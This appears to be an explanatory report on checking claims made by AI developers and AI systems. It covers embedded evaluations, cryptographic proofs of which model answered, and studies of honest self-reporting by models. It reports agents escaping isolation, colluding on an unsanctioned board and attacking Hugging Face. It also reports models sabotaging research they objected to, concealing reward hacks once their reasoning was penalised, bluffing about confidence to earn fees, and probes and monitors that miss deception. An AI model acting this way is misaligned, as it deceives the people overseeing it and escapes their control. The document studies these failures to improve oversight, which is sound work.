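Most outside evaluators of frontier AI have tested models over an external connection, so they could see a model's answers but not how the company used and monitored it internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts in 2026 to learn more by having evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's.

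In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

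The developers granted the access in both cases, and METR published its own reports. METR depends on donations and has said it does not take payment from AI companies for evaluations, although they have given it free access and computing credits. But it has a stake in what it finds, because a developer can decline to invite it back, and an alarming finding may help it raise money from donors who worry about AI.

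The evaluators' reviews were limited. At Anthropic, METR examined only some of the monitoring systems. At OpenAI, the team could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. There were also so many records that the team left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Its count of agents is probably more reliable than its explanation of their motive.

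The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised to do so continuously. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would tell readers whether the missing material affected the conclusions. The developer would also have to give the evaluator a reason whenever it refused access.

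These terms would make omissions easier to interpret, but the developer would still choose who checks it. In American nuclear power, banking and meat production, the law gives inspectors access whether or not the company wants them there.

### Government testers and hired auditors

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, so British taxpayers pay for its tests. It publishes its own reports, but it has relied on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models since its founding in 2023. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), it reported that both OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run. It concluded that this supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the models' hacking abilities.

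The institute ran the test with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is good evidence of what the models can do, but it doesn't show how they would perform against a company that was actively defending its network, or how much an ordinary customer could get them to do with the safeguards on. The institute published its own error, which gives readers some reason to trust the rest of the report. But it has a stake in keeping developers' cooperation, and perhaps in finding dangers that justify its budget.

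The White House's plan relies on AI companies to find their own auditors. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will hire their auditors before those standards are settled.

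A company normally pays the auditor it hires and can choose another the next year, as factories in Gujarat could before the experiment. An Illinois law that Charnock and colleagues cite has the same weakness, since it requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year. To fix this, companies could pay into a common fund and a public body could assign the auditors. The accord's auditors will also need clear rules on what they may see and publish, or the public will learn little from an audit except that it took place.

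### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet messages and payments secret. They said in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that their researchers had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected methods and are withholding how and exactly when they found the weaknesses.

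The companies also said in the announcement that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's *post-quantum* standards, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers.

The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government before announcing them. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". One was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Its mathematicians could have exposed a false report, and a company that deceived them would have antagonized a powerful agency.

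British officials then confirmed the finding. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment.

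How much the British confirmation adds depends on whether British mathematicians checked the work themselves. Whitehouse said that his agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. If US officials would endorse a true finding 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, their endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 18. An equally careful British check would also have a ratio of 18, but simply repeating the American judgement would have a ratio of 1, which adds no evidence. A listener who thinks the British were as likely to have repeated the judgement as to have checked the work should give their confirmation a ratio of only about 1.8.

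Both companies also said that they would move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. An expensive act is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would be less willing to pay for it. These companies would have had to make the move eventually, so only the extra cost of moving early counts. Suppose the move costs $200 million whenever they make it. If rushing adds $50 million, and spending the money three and a half years early costs about $30 million in lost interest, the extra cost is about $80 million. The NSA was also urging operators of sensitive government networks to hurry, so a company might have moved early even if its own models had found nothing.

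So far the early move is only a promise, but outsiders will be able to check part of it. Anyone who connects to a company's website can see which cryptographic methods its servers use, but not which ones it uses internally.

The public could compare this announcement with results that Anthropic had published in full. Five days earlier, the company had released a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the post-quantum standards, after first sharing it with the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had obtained a copy, called the result "very significant" but said that it did not concern RSA, a method that secures much of the web (Constantin, 2026, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*). Because independent cryptographers had the mathematics, they were able to judge that the attack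 wasn't practical.

For the December weaknesses, different parts of the claim have very different support.

| Part of the claim | Support available to the public |
|---|---|
| Cryptography now in use has newly found weaknesses | US agencies and a British official agree |
| The two companies found them separately | The companies' word, though US agencies also mentioned several companies |
| AI models did most of the work | The companies' word at most |
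| The post-quantum standards are unaffected | The companies' word, and US guidance that still recommends the standards |
| There is no immediate threat | The companies and both governments agree, but all of them want to prevent panic |

The companies' statement is also vague about how much the AI contributed. They wrote that researchers found the weaknesses while testing models, but ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) carried a report that the models themselves had found them. The report may well be right, but the public can't tell how much guidance the researchers gave the models.

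Rivals who separately find the same thing are more credible than one company alone, and the early-warning model described earlier suggests that a warning is most credible when a rival can soon check it. But a listener should not count Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement as two independent reports, because the companies wrote it together, consulted the government about what to disclose and when, and share an interest in the result. Both sell AI that looks more powerful if it can find flaws in the internet's defences, and both want a reputation for handling such discoveries responsibly. In the statement, they also defend their research, arguing that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

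Governments had their own reasons to sound calm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that cryptocurrencies had plunged and cybersecurity shares had soared after a week of confusing warnings. Suppose officials would deny an immediate threat 98% of the time if there were none and, to gain time for repairs, 70% of the time if there were one. Their denial would then lower the estimated probability of an immediate threat only from 10% to 7.4%.

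The British agency left its timetable unchanged, which is more reassuring than what it said. The most important systems are still due to move by the end of 2030. If the agency expected an attack within months, it would probably have brought that deadline forward, unless it feared that a new date would reveal too much.

Readers can be fairly confident that the companies found something real, but they have much less evidence of how serious it is. Nobody has given them a way to tell whether the companies found a small mathematical flaw or a method that will fail within a few years.

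### Proving a claim while keeping the secret

Withholding a dangerous discovery is often sensible, but the public does not have to rely on the claimant's word alone, because cryptographers have several ways to prove part of a claim without revealing the rest.

The simplest cryptographic tool is a *commitment*, which works like a sealed and dated envelope. A company writes a full description of its discovery, adds a long random number, and puts the document through a *hash function*, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. It publishes only the string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the document, and the random number stops people from guessing likely texts and checking whether one produces the same string. Changing a single comma in the document would produce a different string. When the company later releases the document and the random number,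 anyone can therefore repeat the calculation and confirm that the company had written exactly that text by the date it published the string.

A cryptographic commitment proves when someone wrote a claim down, but not that the claim is true. As with pre-registered plans, readers also need to know how many commitments each person has made. The joint statement of 5 December contained no commitment. If each company had published one on the day of its discovery, the public could eventually have checked the dates, although this would not have proved that the two companies had never talked.

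A *solved public challenge* can prove an ability. Suppose a company says it can break a cryptographic method whose security depends on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its two prime factors. Someone else publishes such a number, and the company publishes the factors. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying them, and the company need not reveal how it found them. Someone else has to choose the number because the company could otherwise pick two primes and multiply them to produce it.

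Anthropic solved a challenge of this kind in July 2026, when it published an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, explains that the attack ran in a few hours against a weakened version that HAWK's designers had provided for the purpose. Attacking the full-strength version would still take an impractical amount of work, but the attack roughly halved HAWK's security in bits. For a method with 128 bits of security, that would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. Solving the challenge proved that the attack worked at a small scale, but experts needed the published mathematics to judge its effect at full strength.

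Solving a challenge tells attackers which method is weak, and Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to avoid that in December. A *zero-knowledge proof* can avoid this because it convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a woman can prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. When he shows them again, she tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After enough rounds, he is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

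In the same way, a company can prove that it knows the solution to a mathematical challenge without showing the solution. It can also prove that it has solved at least one of ten challenges, each for a different cryptographic method, without revealing which. Such a proof would have suited the December announcement only if the companies could carry out an attack. If they had found a weakness that cut the work from a trillion years to a million, they still couldn't have solved the challenge.

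*Machine-checked mathematics* can establish theoretical results too. A mathematician writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. The author's stake hardly matters, because anyone can run the checker. The main drawback for a company that wants to keep its discovery secret is that a published proof normally reveals the method. The company could instead show the proof to a few trusted reviewers, but the public would again have to trust them.

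Readers also have to check that the proof is about the right thing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Claude model proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that such a proof covers only the description of the program and the requirements that somebody wrote down. Their company specialises in such checks, so they gain from saying that experts are still needed, but the point is sound, because a program proved never to read outside its own memory can still send a user's password to a stranger if no requirement forbids it.

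### Proving which model gave an answer

A developer could give evaluators a well-behaved model to test and then sell customers a different one, and neither group could easily tell from the answers. Cryptography can solve this problem. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. Researchers from Anthropic, the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare took part in the work.

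FlashProve combines a commitment with a zero-knowledge proof, as does *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025). The provider first publishes a commitment to its model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. After answering a request, it produces a proof that those weights generated the answer. The user's computer checks the proof against the commitment. The proof reveals nothing about the weights, which companies want to keep secret. An evaluator could demand such proofs during a test, and customers could later check their own answers against the same commitment.

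Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Preparing the commitment took about 39 minutes and would cover roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. One specialised chip could then prove about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. An ordinary processor took about 17 seconds to check a FlashProve proof.

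Proving an answer still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing it, so a provider would be unlikely to prove every answer. It could instead prove a random sample, because FlashProve can produce proofs after the model has answered. Proving one request in 1,000 would add 7–9% to the total chip time. A provider that secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers would have a 0.6% chance of passing 100 random checks, provided that it could not predict which answers users would ask it to prove. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes faster proofs that provide less certainty. These would suit audits in which a provider faces a heavy penalty if caught.

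Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes that the prototype also limits each request to 1,024 tokens (fewer than 800 English words), while an AI agent may work through many thousands. A commitment to the weights doesn't cover the filters, hidden instructions and monitoring that a company adds around its model, so two services with the same weights could offer very different protection.

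Users also have to trust the proof system. The team used Lean to prove its main security guarantees and to write a slow reference version of the checking program. But according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Someone has to compare them by hand, and people outside Anthropic can do this because Anthropic published the code.

### Why nobody can prove that a model is safe

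A computer can check whether a particular model produced a particular answer, because the calculation is finished and the request, the weights and the answer are all fixed. The same kind of check can't establish that a model is safe, because that claim covers every request that anyone will make and everything that people will do with the answers.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵¹²⁰ possible requests of 1,024 tokens. That number alone would not rule out a proof that a model's answers are harmless, since mathematicians often prove statements about infinitely many cases. The deeper problem is that such a proof needs an exact definition of harm, and nobody has one. The same explanation of a poison might help a doctor treat a patient or help someone commit murder, and nothing in the model's arithmetic distinguishes the two uses.

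Cryptography can make safety evidence harder to fake. A developer could commit to its weights, let an evaluator choose the questions, and prove that the committed model gave each answer. The public could then trust the score without seeing the weights, but would still have to interpret it. If a model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 randomly chosen requests, an evaluator can be about 95% confident that it gives harmful answers to fewer than one in 1,000 requests of the same kind. At 100 million requests a day, that could still mean up to 100,000 harmful answers daily. The estimate also may not hold for attackers, who look for requests the evaluator didn't try, or for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

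Developers can prove some narrower safety claims. For example, a developer could prove that the software separating a test environment from the internet blocks every connection that is not on an approved list. Such a proof would be much stronger evidence than a general promise that test environments are secure, which California accuses OpenAI of making. But it would depend on staff installing the software correctly, and it would not cover an agent that escaped by misusing an approved connection.

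## When the claimant is an AI system

Proof that a particular model produced an answer is not a reason to believe the answer. This matters most when people ask a model about itself, such as whether it cheated on a task, how likely its work is to be right, or whether it would resist being shut down.

### How a model can have a stake

Although a model earns no salary and owns no shares, training can push it towards one answer regardless of the truth. A listener only needs to know whether such a push exists. Developers reinforce the answers that human or automated graders prefer. Suppose graders can't tell whether a model ran its tests, and approve of "all the tests passed" 80% of the time and "I skipped two tests" 50% of the time. Training will then push the model towards the first answer, although nobody intended it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) cites research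 in which training on human feedback made models manipulative, deceptive or too eager to please.

A model may also act as if it cared what happens to it or what people use it for. If it has goals that its developer would want to remove, admitting to them would give the developer a reason to retrain it. Anthropic has published transcripts in which models covertly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. Anthropic competes with Google and leads with the clearest examples it found, so the transcripts are better evidence that such sabotage happens than of how often it happens.

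The developer also has a stake in the conclusion and shapes what the model says about itself. Suppose a developer trains all its models to say that they would accept being shut down. If 99% of the models that would accept it say so, and so do 97% of those that would not, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.02. It is therefore almost no evidence that a model would accept shutdown, and amounts to an unverified assurance from the developer.

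A model's claim that it is dangerous deserves the same doubt. Models learn from text that includes many stories about rogue machines, and a user who wants an alarming screenshot can ask leading questions until they get one.

### Which devices carry over

Fining a model is pointless because it owns nothing, so the developer would pay. The developer can instead retrain the model. A fine makes lying more expensive without changing the liar's motives, whereas retraining changes the model itself. Retraining may remove the model's tendency to misreport, or only its tendency to misreport in ways that graders notice.

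Costly signals also work poorly when the claimant is an AI system. An employee who resigns gives up pay that outsiders can estimate, but nobody knows what, if anything, a model gives up by refusing a task, and its developer bears the cost of the delay.

Reputation works differently for an AI system because developers can copy it. A copy that answers one user and then stops has no future business that a lie could harm. But all copies of a model share the same weights, so a lie in one conversation is evidence about how the model behaves in millions of others. A model's track record becomes much less useful when the developer releases a new version, which now happens every few months.

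Copying also lets evaluators measure the likelihood ratio of a claim directly, which they could never do with a chief executive. They can take 500 tasks on which a model cheated and 500 on which it didn't, and ask it each time whether it cheated. If it denies cheating on 99% of the tasks where it didn't cheat and 30% of those where it did, a denial should lower an evaluator's estimate of the probability that it cheated from 10% to 3.3%. Asking 1,000 copies about a single new case would add much less, because copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes. The measured rates apply only if the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

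Pre-registration and outside checking carry over with little change, since neither depends on what the claimant owns.

### Eight models in the sender's role

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1, its bias and the payoff rule, and wrote one message. A statistical program played the receiver and learned from the collected messages how to estimate the number. The researchers tested five levels of bias and three kinds of instructions, which were neutral, stressed the model's own payoff or stressed honesty. They called the models 39,569 times.

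The table shows how much the messages revealed under these instructions, on a scale where 0 means they revealed nothing and 1 means the receiver can place the number in the right twentieth of the range. It leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | Models' messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
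| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who knows this pattern can subtract the bias and recover the truth, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. Stressing payoff instead of honesty made almost no difference. The students in Cai and Wang's experiment also revealed more than the theory allows, but their exaggeration was much less regular.

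Lack of skill doesn't fully explain the models' openness. In another round, the researchers told each model how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash then named a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65–80%. Two other reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, did so in 20–64%, and the four models that don't reason at length before answering almost never did.

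It is less clear whether the reasoning models worked out the strategy or recalled it, since the formula for the intervals is standard and was probably in their training data. As a control, the researchers gave the models an interval count that was two too high and impossible in any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9–35% of its messages, despite the false hint. No other model did so in more than 2%.

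The models also did worse when they played the equilibrium in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. The receiver had already learned to interpret each model's messages, so the sender lost less by revealing everything than by naming intervals.

The study nearly reported a very different result because its preregistered receiver program misread many of the messages. The program took the first number in each message and fit a straight line from those numbers to the true ones. This worked while the models wrote bare numbers, but once they started naming intervals, the program read "Interval 7" as 7 and "the state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and put both on the same scale. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the program scored it at 0.17 and counted only two categories. A corrected program scored it at 0.54 and counted six.

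None of the checks built into the program revealed the error. The researchers confirmed it without a statistical model, by searching the raw messages for stated intervals and comparing them with the theory. A second registered formula was also wrong, because it could never count more than two categories. Pre-registration had stopped the researchers from choosing a flattering analysis after seeing the results, but it had also committed them to a faulty one. Readers can check the correction because the researchers published all the messages and kept the original results alongside the new ones.

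These results are weak evidence that a model would be honest about its own safety. The number in the game was arbitrary, and the receiver's guess had no consequences for the model. Telling the truth was also the best strategy, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what models would do if vagueness were the better strategy. If a model has sabotaged a test, however, a truthful answer could lead its developer to retrain it, and past training may have rewarded denials.

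### An agent that earns a fee when users trust it

Arghal and colleagues studied a case where an AI agent does benefit from misreporting. In their game, a user has a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which always succeeds but takes effort, or pay the agent a smaller fee and risk failure. The agent knows whether a task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. It collects the fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails.

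Suppose a completed task is worth $10 to a user, doing it herself costs her $4 in effort, and an agent charges $1. She nets $6 by doing the work herself, so she should delegate only if the agent's chance of success is above 70%. An agent with a 30% chance on a hard task can still report high confidence and earn the $1. But it will fail 70% of the time, and a failure may lose it the next job. If that job is also worth $1, the bluff gains $1 and loses 70 cents on average, so it is profitable. If future work is worth $2, the average loss is $1.40, and bluffing every time is no longer profitable. An agent whose reputation would survive a failure will bluff no matter how much it values future work.

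Honest reporting is never an equilibrium in this game. If the user believed every report, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so bluffing wouldn't hurt the agent's reputation and the agent would start to bluff. The agent may also report less confidence than it has, but only if the user thinks that most agents are dishonest.

The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and gave it its true chance of success on each task, so that any misreport came from the incentives, not ignorance. They tried 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee. The model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. A report of high confidence therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, which would raise the estimated probability that a task is easy from 50% to 64%.

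The model bluffed less than the theory predicts, apparently because it misjudged the user. When she was certain to accept a report of high confidence, the model put the chance at 68% on average. It also underestimated how well its reputation would survive a failure. Given those estimates, 95% of the time it chose the report it expected to benefit it most, so a model that predicted users' responses more accurately might bluff more.

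The pattern also appeared with real multiple-choice mathematics questions, on which the model had to judge its own chances. When the researchers asked for its confidence outside the game, it averaged 82%, and the model got 73% of the answers right. The game's incentives widened that gap from about 10 percentage points to 19. They also made high confidence less informative. When the model reported confidence of 90% or more, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

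Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who trusted the model would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent, because the model bluffs. A user who knew exactly how often it bluffed could recover less than a third of that loss. She couldn't recover the rest because the model gives the same report for both easy and hard tasks, so even a sceptical user can't tell them apart. In the Crawford–Sobel experiment, a receiver could subtract a constant exaggeration because the models could write any number, but this isn't possible when an agent can say only "high" or "low".

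In both experiments, the payoffs existed only in the prompt, so the results show what a model does when instructed to pursue fees or influence. A commercial agent would behave this way only if its instructions or training gave it a similar goal, which could happen if its developer trained it to retain customers.

### When someone can check part of the report

Many self-reports mix checkable and uncheckable claims. Logs will show whether a coding agent ran its tests, but not whether it tried its best. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studied this mixture by having five language models play both sides of job applications, insurance claims and used-car sales. The sender knew 12 or 24 facts, half of them checkable, and gained if the receiver formed a favourable impression. The receiver could make only a few checks, each at a cost, and the sender was penalised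 if a check exposed a lie.

The researchers then varied how much the receiver could check for one pair, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When the receiver could check nothing, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver could see the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped fabricating but left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with full checking and least accurate with none.

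Omission was common under the ordinary rules too. With 12 facts, three of the five models left out less than a fifth of the information, weighted by importance. With 24 facts, all five left out at least half, partly because the sender was penalized for each claim. An evaluator who asks a model for an open-ended account of its work should therefore expect gaps, even if every statement is true. Asking about specific actions, such as whether the model edited a test file or used the internet, makes an omission much easier to notice.

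Models that did well as senders tended to do badly as receivers. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the best persuaders but judged other models' claims poorly, while Gemini 3 Flash was the reverse. A developer that wants one AI to check another's reports should test the checker in that role and not assume that the more capable model will check better.

### A penalty that removed the admission

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a good score through a shortcut its developer did not intend. This text can be more revealing than the final answer because the model doesn't write it for the user. It is useful as evidence only as long as nothing in training discourages candour in the reasoning.

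Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which that condition failed. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61% during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of the model's hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

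If those features track the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. The behaviour got worse, but someone counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement, and someone counting open admissions would have seen a small one.

Reasoning that didn't mention a hack also became weaker evidence of good behaviour. Suppose that 10% of solutions were hacks at the start, so 12.6% were by the end, and that the model never mentioned a hack it hadn't taken. Then, when the reasoning didn't mention a hack, the chance that the model had taken one rose from 1.2% to 5%.

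Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The result comes from one small run that was not part of any product, so the size of the effect could be very different in a large model. But Google had little to gain from publishing its own mistake, which makes the finding more believable.

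Models also differ in how well they can control the content of their reasoning when asked. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro does better on a benchmark of this skill than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark did not exist yet. When a model is better at keeping a subject out of its reasoning, a transcript that omits the subject is weaker evidence that the model did not consider it.

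### Training models to confess

Developers can also try to reward models for honesty. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Manas Joglekar described a method they call confessions. After the model has answered, it writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A grader scores this report only for honesty. An admission never lowers the score for the original answer, so a model that has cheated gains nothing in training by hiding it.

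In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. How good that result is depends on how often the model misbehaved overall. It failed to confess to about one instance in nine if it misbehaved in 40% of cases, but to nearly half if it misbehaved in 10%.

The method has two weaknesses. A model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't detected, so an honest report may still be wrong. The grader may also misjudge whether a confession is honest. If it scores confessions higher for sounding frank, or misses faults that are hard to find, training will reward the model for admitting small faults and omitting serious ones. Google's accident shows how easily a grader can train a model to hide something. OpenAI's method reduces that danger by keeping the two scores separate, but an ordinary programming error can break that separation,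 as happened at Google.

### Checking a report against the model's internal activity

A researcher who doubts a model's account can examine the calculations that produced it. One tool is a *probe*, a simple formula that uses the numbers inside a network as it writes to estimate whether the text is deceptive. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B. With the threshold set so that a probe flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers in their tests.

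Those figures are less reassuring when deception is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive. The probe would catch about 97 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest answers, so only about 9% of its alarms would be right. The probe is still useful for deciding which answers to investigate, but an alarm isn't enough to conclude that a model has lied.

A probe also learns from examples that researchers have labelled, often ones in which they told the model to deceive, so it may miss deception that arises in other ways. If a developer then trains the model until the probe stops raising alarms, it repeats Google's mistake with the model's internals, since the model may learn to deceive in a form that the probe can't detect. Reserving some probes for testing would make such deception easier to notice.

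Internal checks can also test whether models can detect their own internal activity well enough to report it accurately. In another 2025 experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the pattern for an idea into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the idea about 20% of the time. Even an honest model can't give a dependable account of its own workings if it misses most such changes. Newer models may do better, but the only way to know is to test each one.

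### Keeping promises to AI systems

If a model has goals of its own, its developer could offer it something in return for revealing them. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* considers how to make such an offer credible. Here the developer is the claimant, and the model has to decide whether to believe the offer.

Models have good reasons to doubt that a developer's offer is real. People control everything a model sees and can erase what it remembers, and researchers constantly test models with invented situations. Suppose a model would lose 5 units of whatever it values by confessing, because the developer would then retrain it, and the developer offers 10 units in return. The offer is worth accepting only if the model thinks it has at least an even chance of being real. If the model thinks that 19 in 20 such offers are tests, the developer would have to offer more than 100 units.

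Redwood Research proposes that developers never deceive models about deals, which would rule out fake offers of payment for evidence of bad intentions. It also proposes an *honesty string*, a fixed sequence of characters that a company would include only in messages that were entirely true. The company would filter the string out of users' messages so that outsiders couldn't misuse it. Finally, Redwood proposes that if a model lost out by helping people, particularly because someone had deceived it, the company would try to compensate it later. The company would keep the model's weights and the relevant records so that it could work out what it owed.

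These rules would limit safety testing, though Redwood Research would still allow the invented situations that evaluators need to find out whether a model would seize power if it could. Redwood wants to protect only situations that resemble a real negotiation, and concedes that the boundary is vague. It also knows of no way for a model to verify a cryptographic signature within its own calculations, so the model would have to trust the company's filter.

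Payment can also produce false confessions. If a reward led 90% of models with dangerous goals to confess, along with 60% of harmless ones, a dangerous model would be only 1.5 times as likely to confess as a harmless one. Redwood Research would therefore like such claims to come with evidence that people can evaluate, such as a hidden behaviour they can reproduce. A developer that hopes to sell the model may not want to pay for that evidence, so an outside body might be a better buyer.

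The plan also assumes that models want something people can give them, which nobody has established. But a promise not to lie about deals does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. Enforcement is a harder problem, because a model can't sue a company that breaks its word. Redwood Research suggests that companies announce their policies so that future models will learn about them from their training data. Those models could learn about broken promises the same way, so a company that expected to bargain with them would have a reason to keep its word now.
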